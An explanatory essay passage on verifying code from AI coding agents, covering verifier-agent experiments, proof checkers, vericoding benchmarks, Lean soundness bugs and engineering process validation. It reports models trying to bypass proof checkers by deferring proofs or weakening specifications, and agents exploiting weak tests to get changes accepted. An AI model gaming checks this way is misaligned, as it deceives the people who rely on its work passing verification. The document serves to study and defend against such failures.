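In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tested an arrangement designed to keep the checker from inheriting the coding agent's assumptions. A builder agent writes a program and its own tests. A verifier agent starts a fresh session with only the specification and the name of the part to test, and writes tests that are then frozen. In a second phase, the verifier can read the code but not change it, and it adds more tests. Some of these target mutants (versions of the code with small, deliberate changes) that its earlier tests failed to detect.

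If a test fails, the builder learns which input caused the problem and what went wrong. It never sees the test itself, for the same reason that StrongDM holds out scenarios. The verifier doesn't repair anything, because it would then be judging its own work. In the full proposal, a person also approves a list of what the tests must show and makes the final decision to release, but the experiment left out those two steps.

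It used three small services, each with ten requirements. Sion and April wrote one that handles documents and payments, and models from Mistral and Alibaba wrote the other two, for booking rooms and lending equipment. Sion and April dropped another service, written by a Google model, when repeated corrections failed to make it usable. Each service came with a correct reference program and a set of *seeded faults*, small changes that made the program fail hidden tests but not the visible ones. There were 46 faults in all.

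The builder was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the verifier was either the same model or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every arrangement ran five times on each service. Before the main runs, Sion and April registered a prediction that the same-model verifier, using both phases, would detect more faults than the builder's own tests. They also registered a prediction that the two verifiers would differ, in either direction.

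| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected | Correct programs blocked, of 15 | Blocked after correcting the test runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, from the specification | 90.6% | 13 | 6 |
| Same model, with the code | 93.7% | 11 | 6 |
| Same model, both phases | 95.4% | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 85.1% | 4 | 0 |

Both predictions held. The same-model verifier did better on 11 faults and the builder on one, with no difference on the other 34. On the equipment service they did equally well. Where the verifier did better, the builder had usually written a subtle feature correctly but not tested it. For example, the key that prevents duplicate payments should be tied to the user's account. The builder wrote this correctly, but its tests did not catch a seeded fault that tied the key to a single login session.

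GPT-5.5 did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none. The comparison covered only one pair of models, so the result may mean that GPT-5.5 was a weaker tester. It doesn't show that using a different company's model is useless in general.

After the runs, Sion and April discovered that their test runner had not supplied the inputs that some tests needed. Those tests crashed on every program, even the correct reference, and made up 282 of the 323 tests counted as invalid. In one run, the builder had correctly diagnosed the problem and left the code unchanged. Sion and April kept the registered results and rescored the tests separately. Both findings held after rescoring. The same-model verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on none, and better than GPT-5.5 on ten and worse on none. The study's public files list all departures from the registered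 protocol.

The correction didn't remove all the false alarms. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were wrong, but a single wrong test is enough to block a program. The two-phase verifier still blocked eight of 15 correct programs. Some of its tests required the service to accept passwords containing characters that the computer can't encode, though the specification neither requires nor forbids this.

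The study has two important limits. The builder wrote a correct program every time, so a same-model verifier had no misreading of the specification to share. The experiment therefore measured how thoroughly each agent tests, but not the correlation in the formula. The two-phase verifier also used about 126,000 extra tokens per run, while the builder got no extra budget to improve its own tests. Sion and April attribute the better tests to the fresh session, but some of the gain may come from the extra work. Giving the builder the same budget to write more tests would help separate the two effects.

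Starting from the specification also helped reveal what it left unclear. In 91% of runs, the first phase produced at least one question about an unclear point. For example, a verifier can hardly write down the price of a $100.05 order without a rule for rounding half a cent.

### Making a checker more independent

Using a different model is the easiest step, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Gemini found a bug that the other reviewers missed, while adding GPT-5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 brought no improvement. Adding reviewers is also expensive. Yang and colleagues found that using several agents improved detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost, while telling one agent to explore the code more widely improved it by 5.8% at 1.1 times the cost.

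Controlling what information the checker gets looks more promising. In Yang and colleagues' tests, some reviewers missed bugs because they relied on misleading change descriptions or code comments. A checker that reads the builder's explanation can repeat the builder's misunderstanding. The shop should therefore withhold that explanation, at least at first, and supply its own rules about gift cards, coupons and rounding.

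A team can also require evidence that anyone can run. If a reviewer reports that the discount function is wrong, it has to provide an order for which the function returns the wrong price. Many false alarms then become easy to dismiss, and one reviewer can show that it is right even if 14 others disagree. Current reviewers seldom work this way unprompted. The best one in Yang and colleagues' study ran code in only 9.7% of its turns.

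Running the function shows that it charges $100 for a $100 order, but the reviewer has to learn from the specification that it should charge $90.

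## Proof that does not depend on who wrote the code

Anyone can confirm that the discount function is wrong by running it on an order that it prices wrongly. Showing that it is right for every order is harder, because there are always more orders to try. But if the agent could support that claim with evidence that a simple program can check, the team would not need to know how the agent works, how often it makes mistakes or whether it would write the same code again. The team would only have to trust the checker and the few other things that the check relies on. Together these are the *trusted base*, the parts of a verification system that must be correct for its verdict to count.

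### Checking a product without redoing it

This arrangement is useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, gave a well-known example in 1977. Suppose someone needs to multiply two matrices, *A* and *B*, each a table of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns. The schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications, which is a billion if *n* is 1,000. An untrusted program returns a matrix *C* that is supposed to be the product.

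A checker can test *C* using a column *r* of *n* random zeros and ones. It multiplies *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result, and separately multiplies *C* by *r*. If *C* is the true product, both calculations give the same column. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only *n*² multiplications, so the check takes three million instead of a billion.

For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 51 in place of 50. With the column (0, 1), the first route gives (22, 50) and the second gives (22, 51), so the check exposes the error. With (1, 0), both routes give (19, 43), and the wrong answer passes. The column (1, 1) also exposes the error and (0, 0) does not, so two of the four possible columns reveal it and the check has an even chance of catching it.

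Each round catches a wrong *C* at least half the time. If *C* is wrong, the difference *AB* − *C* has at least one nonzero entry *d*. When the row containing *d* is multiplied by the random column, the other entries contribute some total *t*, and *d* is added only if the matching number in the column is 1. The result is *t* or *t* + *d*, with equal chances. These can't both be zero, and any nonzero result makes the two routes disagree. If the checker picks a new column for each round, the chance of missing an error in *k* rounds is at most 2^−*k*. Twenty rounds bring that below one in a million and take 60 million multiplications.

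As with the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, the bound comes from the checker's random choices. It holds whether *C* came from a faulty program, a language model or a saboteur, as long as the producer can't predict the columns. A producer who knew that the checker always used (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of *C* undetected. StrongDM hides its scenarios from its agents for much the same reason.

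### Evidence for answers and for programs

A *certifying algorithm* returns each answer with a certificate that makes the answer easy to check. For example, if asked for the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462, it might return 21 with the numbers −3 and 7 as the certificate. The checker confirms that 21 divides both, and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides this sum, so it can't be larger than 21. A faulty program that returned 7 could not supply a valid certificate, because every sum of this form is a multiple of 21. The checker rejects any answer without a valid certificate, so a bug in the program may leave the user without an answer but can't make the checker accept a wrong one.

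*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in 1997, checks a whole program once, before it runs. Suppose the owner of a computer lets strangers install small programs in the core of its operating system. The owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. A stranger supplies a program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer works out from the program what must be true for it to be safe, and checks that the proof establishes exactly this. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the policy.

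Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced *translation validation* in 1998 for compilers and other programs that generate code. A validator takes each source program and its translation and tries to prove that the two behave alike, so no one has to prove that the compiler always translates correctly. Even the compiler that Van Doren imagined, which chooses storage slots at random, would be acceptable under this approach.

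| Method | What the producer supplies | What the checker does | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' check | A matrix | Compares two short calculations on random columns | The checker's arithmetic and its random numbers |
| Certifying algorithm | An answer and a certificate | Confirms that the certificate fits the answer | The checker, and the argument that a valid certificate makes the answer right |
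| Proof-carrying code | A program and a proof of safety | Derives the safety conditions from the program and checks the proof | The policy, the checker and its description of the processor |
| Translation validation | A translation of a source program | Proves that both behave alike | The validator and its definitions of both languages |
| Code with a proof of correctness | A program and a proof that it meets a specification | Checks every step of the proof | The specification, the proof checker, and whatever compiles and runs the program |

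### Validating NASA's generated code

NASA uses a language called Copilot, unrelated to the coding assistants of that name, to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. A monitor watches sensor readings and triggers a response when something goes wrong. Copilot's compiler turns each monitor into a C program. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a validator that tries to prove each translation correct.

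One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on below 18 degrees and turns it off above 21. The Copilot version treats the temperatures as an endless stream, while the C version stores only five and overwrites the oldest each time. The validator first proves that the five stored values match the stream at the start. It then proves that if they match at any step, both versions send the same commands to the heater and the values still match at the next step. Together, these two proofs cover every step the thermostat takes. The validator also proves either that the C program can't crash, or that it crashes only when the Copilot version would.

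When Scott and colleagues ran the validator on examples from Copilot's test suite, they found several bugs in the compiler, including memory errors and incorrect C code. In one case, the C version of a function that reports a number's sign returned 1 for zero instead of 0. Copilot's developers have since fixed all the bugs. Building the validator took just under a year, whereas proving a whole compiler correct has usually taken several people several years. The validator checks an intermediate form of the C program, so users still have to trust the later step that produces the processor's instructions.

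The tool can do this because a Copilot program has an exact meaning and the C version closely follows its structure. A request in English to a coding agent has neither advantage. Scott and colleagues also distinguish whether the C code matches the monitor from whether the monitor enforces what people intended, and their tool checks only the first. To get a comparable guarantee for an agent's code, someone has to write the intention in logic.

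### Writing a program with its proof

Dafny, Verus and Lean are systems for writing a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. In Dafny and Verus (which works on Rust code), the author states conditions that must hold at certain points in the program, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. In Lean, the author builds the proof from explicit steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each one. A language model can do the author's work in all three. If the check fails, the model gets an error message and tries again, much as coding agents do when tests fail.

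The model can only prove what the specification asks for. Here is a specification in Dafny for a method that sorts a list of numbers, followed by a program that meets it:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires that no number in the result *b* is larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has nothing out of order, so the proof succeeds. To rule this program out, the author has to add a second condition, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, which requires the result to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

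Stating a specification formally can also expose mistakes in it. Suppose the online shop keeps prices in cents and requires that, for totals of at least 10,000, ten times the price equals nine times the total. No program can meet this requirement for an order of 10,005 cents, because nine times the total is 90,045, which isn't a multiple of ten. The agent's proof attempts would all fail, and somebody would have to ask the shop how to round the half cent before the code reached a customer. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, counts this among the main benefits of proof. He argues that a proof makes every assumption explicit, including wrong ones that tests miss because the tests and the code share them.

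Some assumptions make a proof impossible, but leaving out a requirement doesn't. If nobody writes down that the shop never discounts gift cards, an agent can prove a function correct even though it discounts them.

### How often models succeed

The largest published test of this ability is Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues' *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). *Vericoding* is their word for having a language model generate verified code from a formal specification, as opposed to "vibe coding" from a description in English. They collected 12,504 specifications, removed any existing programs and proofs, and had nine models write their own. Each model usually got five attempts at a task and saw the checker's error messages between attempts.

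| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | GPT-5, 17.9% | 27% |

The last column is more useful here than it would be for ordinary code, where a team may not know which model's program is correct. A proof checker shows which attempts succeeded, so a team could run all nine models and keep any program that passed.

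Dafny works with whole numbers of any size, while Verus has to account for numbers that can become too large for their storage. On a set of tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, at least one model solved 48% in Dafny but only 5% in Verus. For Lean, Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models had learned mostly from proofs about mathematics rather than code. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines, and longer solutions were more likely to fail.

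The models also tried to bypass the checker. Each language has a command that lets an author leave a proof for later, and a model that uses the command hasn't proved anything. Bursuc and colleagues wrote filters to reject such solutions and prevented the models from weakening the specifications.

They then read a small random sample of the successful solutions. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, like the one for sorting, and another 15% had specifications that an earlier translation between languages had distorted. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but the specification didn't match what the original author intended.

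These results are about a year old, and models were improving fast. On an older benchmark, in which models are given a finished Dafny program and must add only the hints that the solver needs, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. The Lean figures are probably the most out of date. Anthropic has since announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). That proof is mathematics, so it doesn't show how well the same models would verify software such as a payment system. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) adds a benchmark closer to that task, in which models must complete and repair proofs inside an existing code repository.

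### A compression library with a proof

De Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes a larger example. His colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib, a widely used C compression library, into Lean. Claude had little guidance and no special training in proofs. It wrote a readable Lean version, ran it against zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The most important theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level. In February 2026, work was still under way on a faster version and a proof that it behaves the same as the readable one.

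The result, called lean-zip, is impressive, but the theorem applies only to inputs smaller than 1,024³ bytes, a limit Claude chose because it was enough to finish the proof. De Moura's slides for a talk in March, *Lean* (2026), nevertheless describe the code as proved "for every possible input".

The theorem by itself also doesn't require compression. A pair of functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it, just as the empty list satisfied the first specification for sorting. The evidence that lean-zip handles real zlib data comes from zlib's tests and from other proofs about parts of the format.

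### What a proof costs

Few teams have proved their software correct, because doing so has been so expensive. Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites seL4, an operating system core that had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, or about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. Kleppmann points out that for most software, the bugs would cost less than the proof. Users also bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have even less reason to pay for proofs.

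He expects AI to change this calculation because language models are becoming good at writing proofs. He thinks the task suits them particularly well because the checker rejects a made-up proof and the agent tries again. People would then mostly write specifications, which he considers much quicker than writing proofs by hand. If an agent could prove its code correct, he would prefer that code to a person's, and he thinks programmers would stop reading it, as they have stopped reading compiler output.

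Martin's comparison of agents with compilers is much stronger in this form. Van Doren objected that a prompt has no defined meaning for the code to preserve. A formal specification has one, and the proof shows that the code conforms to it, even if the agent would write different code tomorrow.

De Moura goes further and argues that easier proof would speed up development. In aviation, car-making and medicine, companies spend years showing that a product is fit for use, and he thinks verified code could reduce that to weeks. As evidence that proofs are getting easier to produce, he reports that one mathematician working with an AI agent took three weeks to formalise the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how common primes are. An earlier effort had taken dozens of people more than a year.

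De Moura leads the project that would benefit most if he is right. He doesn't report how much time or money lean-zip took, so we can't compare it with seL4 on either. He acknowledges that zlib has a clear written standard and is simpler than a database or a distributed system. Together with the benchmark, his examples make a good case that proofs now take much less effort for small, well-specified programs, but they don't yet establish this for systems like seL4.

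Teams also have to keep proofs working as the code changes. De Moura, who created a widely used automatic solver, warns that proofs that depend on such solvers often break when the solver changes, or when someone rewords a specification without changing its meaning. He uses this to argue for Lean, but models did far better in Dafny, which relies on a solver. A team that chooses Lean to make its proofs easier to maintain may therefore find them harder to produce.

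### Bugs outside the proof

A program can have a valid proof and still fail, because the proof covers only part of the system. One of the earliest demonstrations involved CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. In 2011, researchers tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisations, the stages that had been hardest to get right in other compilers, but they did find some in its unverified front end, as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts.

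In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers have to stay in agreement. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or produce wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

The post that recounts the Csmith tests also describes a similar experiment in which a Claude agent looked for ways to break lean-zip. The theorems and documentation had been removed so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, the agent's fuzzing tools ran lean-zip more than 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two bugs outside it.

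One bug was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. An archive lists the size of each file it contains, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking whether the size was plausible. A 156-byte archive could therefore crash the program if it listed a file's size as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes).

The other was in Lean's *runtime*, the code that manages memory and files while a Lean program runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. If *n* was close to the largest number the computer can hold, the sum wrapped around to a small number, like a car's odometer passing 999,999. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and allowed the program to write far more, which could overwrite other data. This affected every Lean program that handled such data, whatever its authors had proved about it. The release notes of Lean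 (2026) for 14 April list a fix.

Csmith's results and the lean-zip experiment support the usual reply from advocates of proof, that verification works where people apply it. The archive bug got through because no theorem ruled it out, and someone could now add one. The 105 million runs are weaker evidence for the proofs than they appear, though, because this kind of fuzzing mainly finds crashes and memory errors, most of which Lean prevents in any program, verified or not. It would not have detected lean-zip decompressing a file into the wrong text, which is the error the existing theorem rules out.

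Both bugs also suggest that once a team has proofs, it should spend its testing time on the code that reads files, talks to the network or charges a card. Tests of that code may still find a good number of bugs, while tests of the verified part are unlikely to find many.

### False proofs

People and AI systems got invalid proofs past Lean's checker several times in the year after Kleppmann wrote, in December 2025, that this was "virtually impossible".

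In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, according to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. Such a bug lets an author prove a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that a faulty discount function is correct. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report and released it on 28 July.

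Lean's September release fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove a contradiction, all found by OpenAI's internal models. Two were in the kernel. The third was in the runtime's counters, which track how many parts of a program are still using a piece of data. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push a counter past its maximum, making the runtime discard data still in use.

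Trail of Bits built a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem without exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean has an option that speeds up a proof by compiling part of it and running the result, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. When extracting a single byte from an impossibly distant position in a text, Lean's logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used both results to prove that the empty text equalled the whole text, a contradiction from which the theorem followed. Lean can list everything a proof assumes, and the list for this one showed that it relied on the compiler.

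A team that accepts unread code from an agent is checking a proof from an untrusted source. Lean's developers stress that the three kernel bugs from September matter only to people checking such proofs, and that triggering them takes a deliberately constructed input. An agent is very unlikely to trigger any of the kernel bugs by accident. But agents have exploited weak tests to get their changes accepted, and the same pressure could lead one to exploit a weak checker.

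The usual defence is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people. Lean hosts a public collection of them so that disagreements can expose bugs. This is N-version programming again, and it has the same weakness. A second kernel, nanoda, also accepted one of September's false proofs. It didn't share July's bug, but Lean reports that Kumar showed how to get one false proof past both kernels by also exploiting an unrelated bug in nanoda.

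Even so, a kernel is much more dependable than a reviewer. It has only a few thousand lines, so people can examine all of them, and it decides an exact question. Once its developers fix a bug, nobody who updates can be fooled by it again. A team can also refuse proofs that rely on the compiler, and recheck old proofs whenever someone finds a new bug.

### Requirements that are hard to state

The remaining difficulty is turning what people want into a formal specification. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to automate this step on nine control systems from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received each written requirement with the corresponding C code and produced conditions that an automatic tool could check. The verification accuracy was 46.5%, about the same as with NASA's existing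 tools, which need more manual work. The generated conditions sometimes reflected a misreading of the requirement.

Newer models would probably do better, but a misread requirement is particularly dangerous in a specification. If a model turns "$100 or more" into "greater than 100", it can then prove the faulty discount function correct. Showing the model the code, as Wang and colleagues did, may increase this risk, because the model can copy the code's mistake into the specification.

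Some requirements don't fit the usual logic. Wang and colleagues note that the logic NASA's tools use can't count events over time, so it couldn't express a rule that the shop blocks a card after three failed payments in an hour. Their own method could handle such rules by adding a counter to the program. In de Moura's example, encryption software must take the same time whatever the secret key is, so that nobody can work out the key by timing the software. A proof can cover this too, if it describes the program in enough detail.

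He also suggests a way to avoid leaving things out of a specification. A person and an AI can write a simple, slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI can then write a fast one and prove that both always give the same result. The simple program returns something for every input, so it can't be incomplete in the way that the sorting specification was. But people have to read it, and it may still contain a wrong decision. If Bun's developers had used their old Zig code as the specification, for example, the agents would have had to prove that the new code reproduced the off-by-one error they copied.

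Other requirements, such as an easy-to-use checkout, have no formal version that anyone would accept. A team can still prove the parts that matter most, for instance that the shop never charges a customer twice or shows one customer's order to another. Tests are weak evidence on such points, whereas a proof covers every case an attacker might try. De Moura reports that Amazon's cloud division has verified Cedar, the software that controls what each user may do in its customers' applications.

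In *Asking the Right Question*, Brando Miranda (2026) sums up this division of labour as "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." De Moura adds that for a medical device or a voting system, people will disagree about what counts as correct, and a formal specification at least lets them see what they disagree about. In the shop's case, an agent could prove that the code follows the discount rule for every possible order, but the owner would still have to decide whether a $109 order should cost less than a $99 one.

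## How other engineering fields accept variable processes

Few programs come with a proof of correctness, and tests and reviews check only part of what a program does. A team that ships unread code is therefore trusting, at least in part, the process that produced it. Manufacturers have long had to trust their processes in the same way for some products, because they can't fully test those products without destroying them.

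Regulators in several industries apply much the same rule. A producer can check each product against its requirements, which is called *output verification*. If it can't or doesn't check everything that matters, it needs *process validation*, which is evidence that the process reliably yields acceptable products. The process doesn't have to be deterministic. Engineers rely on welds and concrete even though no two welds or truckloads of concrete are identical.

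### Medical devices

For decades the main American version of this rule was 21 CFR 820.75, part of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) quality regulation for medical devices. In *Quality System Regulation Process Validation*, Tartal (2015) explained on the FDA's behalf that manufacturers had to validate any process whose results later inspection and testing couldn't fully verify. Sealing a sterile package needs validation because testing the strength of a seal pulls it apart, but cutting a part by hand doesn't, since someone can measure the cut.

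Under the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), which took effect on 2 February 2026, manufacturers now follow an international standard, ISO 13485. MedDeviceGuide, a trade website, identifies clause 7.5.6 as the main requirement for process validation and says the FDA's older expectations still shape its inspections.

The new wording is slightly broader. The old rule covered only products that a manufacturer couldn't fully verify. According to the copy in *7.5.6 Validation of processes for production and service provision*, the clause now applies when the output "cannot be or is not verified" afterwards, so it also covers products that the manufacturer could verify but doesn't. A manufacturer that inspects every product can avoid validation, as Advisera (2017), a training company, points out. A team that could read its agent's code but chooses not to is like a manufacturer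 that skips inspection. This is only an analogy, because regulators treat writing a device's software as design, which goes through separate checks.

Sterilisation is the classic case. To test whether a syringe is sterile, a manufacturer has to open the pack and try to grow microbes from it, and then it can't sell the syringe. The usual requirement is that at most one item in a million may carry a living microbe, which engineers call a *sterility assurance level* of 10⁻⁶. The manufacturer would have to destroy millions of syringes to confirm this by testing.

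It relies instead on a regularity in how microbes die. At a constant temperature, steam kills about the same fraction of them every minute. If *D* is the number of minutes it takes to kill 90%, and an item starts with *N* microbes, the average number alive after *t* minutes is

*N* × 10^(−*t*/*D*)

Suppose *D* is one minute and each syringe starts with a million microbes. After six minutes, an average of one microbe survives on each syringe. After 12 minutes, the average is a millionth, so about one syringe in a million still carries a live microbe. The manufacturer can measure the death rate while there are still plenty of survivors to count, then calculate how long it takes to reach one in a million.

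The calculation is useful only if every load gets those 12 minutes at full temperature. Validation establishes this in three stages. *Installation qualification* shows that the steriliser is properly installed and its instruments are accurate. The FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) tells inspectors to look for calibration before and after the study, because the results are in doubt if an instrument has drifted by the end. *Operational qualification* tests the process at the edges of its permitted range, for example at the lowest temperature and shortest time. Engineers put strips carrying a known number of heat-resistant spores in the places that are hardest for steam to reach. *Performance qualification* repeats the process under normal production conditions to show that it keeps working. Tartal notes that the FDA dropped a proposal to require tests on the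 first three batches, so manufacturers have to justify how many runs are enough.

The manufacturer must also check that the process doesn't harm the product. For example, the radiation used to sterilise a plastic device can weaken it enough that it breaks early.

After validation, operators monitor the conditions that matter, such as temperature, pressure and time. They can plot these on a control chart with two sets of limits. The outer limits mark what is acceptable, and operators investigate when a reading crosses the inner ones, before the process reaches the outer ones. Tartal calls a process *stable* if its performance is consistent and predictable, and *capable* if its remaining variation also fits within the acceptable limits. A machine that always seals pouches too weakly is stable but not capable.

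A manufacturer may have to revalidate the process if it changes the equipment or product, moves production to another site, uses the process for something new or sees quality decline. Even a change of personnel calls for an assessment. The FDA guide treats qualified operators as especially important here because nobody fully checks the results of their work.

Manufacturers often fail to meet these requirements. In 2014 FDA inspectors cited the main validation rule 175 times, more often than any other rule on production and process controls.

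The 1997 guide allowed manufacturers to use adequate production and test records to validate a process already in use. By 2015, Tartal was telling manufacturers that such records generally don't provide enough information by themselves. In September, Martin argued for loosening his harness, saying the agents had become good enough. His argument also relies on past results, but without the production data that a device manufacturer would have to show.

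### Welding

*Production and Process Controls*, a guide to ISO 13485, lists both welding and sterilisation as processes that need validation. A weld can look perfect and still be brittle or cracked inside, and the surest way to test its strength is to break it. Fabricators of bridges, pipelines and pressure vessels therefore combine three kinds of evidence.

Manufacturers begin by qualifying the welding procedure, the written instructions that specify the metal, filler, electric current and any preheating. A welder follows the procedure to make a sample joint, and a laboratory cuts the joint up, bends some pieces and pulls others apart. If the pieces pass, the procedure is approved for similar joints. Under ISO 15614, the usual international standard, a multi-layer sample weld in 20-millimetre steel covers joints from 10 to 40 millimetres thick. A new type of metal or filler, or a joint outside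 that range, generally requires a new sample.

Each welder must then make a test joint to show that they can follow the procedure. This qualification commonly lapses if the welder does not use that welding process for six months.

Finally, inspectors examine the finished welds with *non-destructive tests*. They look for flaws on the surface and use ultrasound or X-rays to find cracks and gaps inside. These tests don't measure strength directly, so a clean X-ray means much less if the welder ignored the procedure.

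Engineers can also make up for less inspection by making the product stronger. For a common type of seam, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for pressure vessels lets a designer count on the full strength of the metal if every seam is fully X-rayed, 85% of it with spot checks, and 70% with no X-rays. A vessel with no X-rays therefore needs walls roughly 40% thicker than one with full X-rays. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much software must be strengthened when its code goes unread.

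The comparison with a coding agent is fairly close. The model resembles the welder, the harness and its instructions resemble the procedure, and tests on the finished code resemble the X-rays. On this view, a team should qualify the model and the harness together, for a stated range of tasks, and still inspect the code they produce.

### Structural concrete

The strength of concrete depends on the cement, the amount of water, the temperature and how well workers compact it. Builders can't test a finished column by crushing it, so workers fill small cube or cylinder moulds with concrete from the same delivery. They let these samples harden and crush them, usually after 28 days, when the column may already be supporting several more floors.

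Because samples of a material vary in strength, designers work with its *characteristic strength*, which in European practice is the value that 95% of results should exceed. Under Eurocode 2, the European design code, concrete with a characteristic cylinder strength of 30 newtons per square millimetre has an assumed average strength of 38. The designer typically divides the characteristic strength by a safety factor of 1.5, giving 20, and separately increases the loads that the building is expected to carry.

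The column therefore has to be safe even if its concrete is only about half as strong as average. If strengths follow a bell curve, fewer than one sample in 20 falls below 30, and about one in 10,000 falls below 20. The safety factor also allows for problems the samples don't show, such as poor compaction in the column itself.

The concrete supplier keeps testing samples throughout production. If they are too weak, engineers may drill cores from the structure or recalculate whether it can still carry its loads. A new source of cement or stone usually means testing the mix again before anyone builds with it.

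### Aviation

Aircraft makers face a problem closer to the online shop's, because they also produce code. Authorities in Europe and the United States accept DO-178C as a way to show that the software on an aircraft is fit to fly. It sorts software into levels by how much harm an error could do. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools engineers use to write and check the software.

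A tool needs *tool qualification*, the procedure for approving a tool so that its output can be used unchecked, only if engineers use it to replace or reduce a required step and don't verify the result. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) gives the example of a generator that turns diagrams into source code. Engineers don't have to qualify the generator if they review the code against the diagrams, but if they skip that review for level A software, the generator must meet the requirements of TQL-1, the strictest tool level.

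The table shows the levels set out by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017).

| Software level and worst effect of a failure | Tool that could introduce an error | Checker whose results also justify skipping other steps | Ordinary checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**, catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
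| **B**, hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| **C**, major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| **D**, minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

In aviation, the strictest tool qualification level, TQL-1, has 76 objectives, and the least strict, TQL-5, has 14. A tool that only checks software faces lighter requirements because it can miss an error but can't add one. The requirements increase when engineers use its results to justify skipping other steps for critical software. By analogy, an AI reviewer would need stronger evidence of its reliability if a team used its approval to skip both human review and some of the tests.

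Aviation's treatment of compilers also weakens Martin's comparison. The Forum explains that projects typically leave the compiler unqualified because engineers test the program it produces, so they don't have to read the compiler's output or take it on trust. By this standard, a team that cites compilers as a reason to stop reading an agent's code would need to test that code thoroughly. Martin had such tests in July, but by September he thought he could largely do without them.

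*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) describes how a code generator is qualified. The generator's developer writes down every rule the tool uses to translate a diagram into code, checks that the rules are right, and then tests that the tool follows them. Qualification covers only the translation, so engineers still have to verify the diagram. Nobody can write such a list of rules for a language model, because there is no fixed translation from an English request to a program.

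The aim is for a tool to be at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces. Seemann proposed the same standard for unread code, but here the people who want to use the tool have to supply the evidence.

Pothon also describes using a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one. The checker must cover everything engineers would otherwise verify in that output, and a single mistake must not be able to affect both tools. Separate development teams or different technical methods can help ensure this. The approach suits coding agents better than qualifying the agent itself, because a proof checker or a fixed set of tests can stay the same when the model changes.

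Engineers can also come to rely more on a checking tool if it has a good record. They first qualify the tool at TQL-5 and keep the other checks running. If their records show that some of those checks never find anything the tool missed, they can propose dropping those checks and qualifying the tool at TQL-4. A software team could make a similar comparison before dropping a test or a reviewer.

The four fields ask for comparable evidence, although they obtain it in different ways.

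| Field | What varies | Evidence before use | What people monitor | What calls for new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
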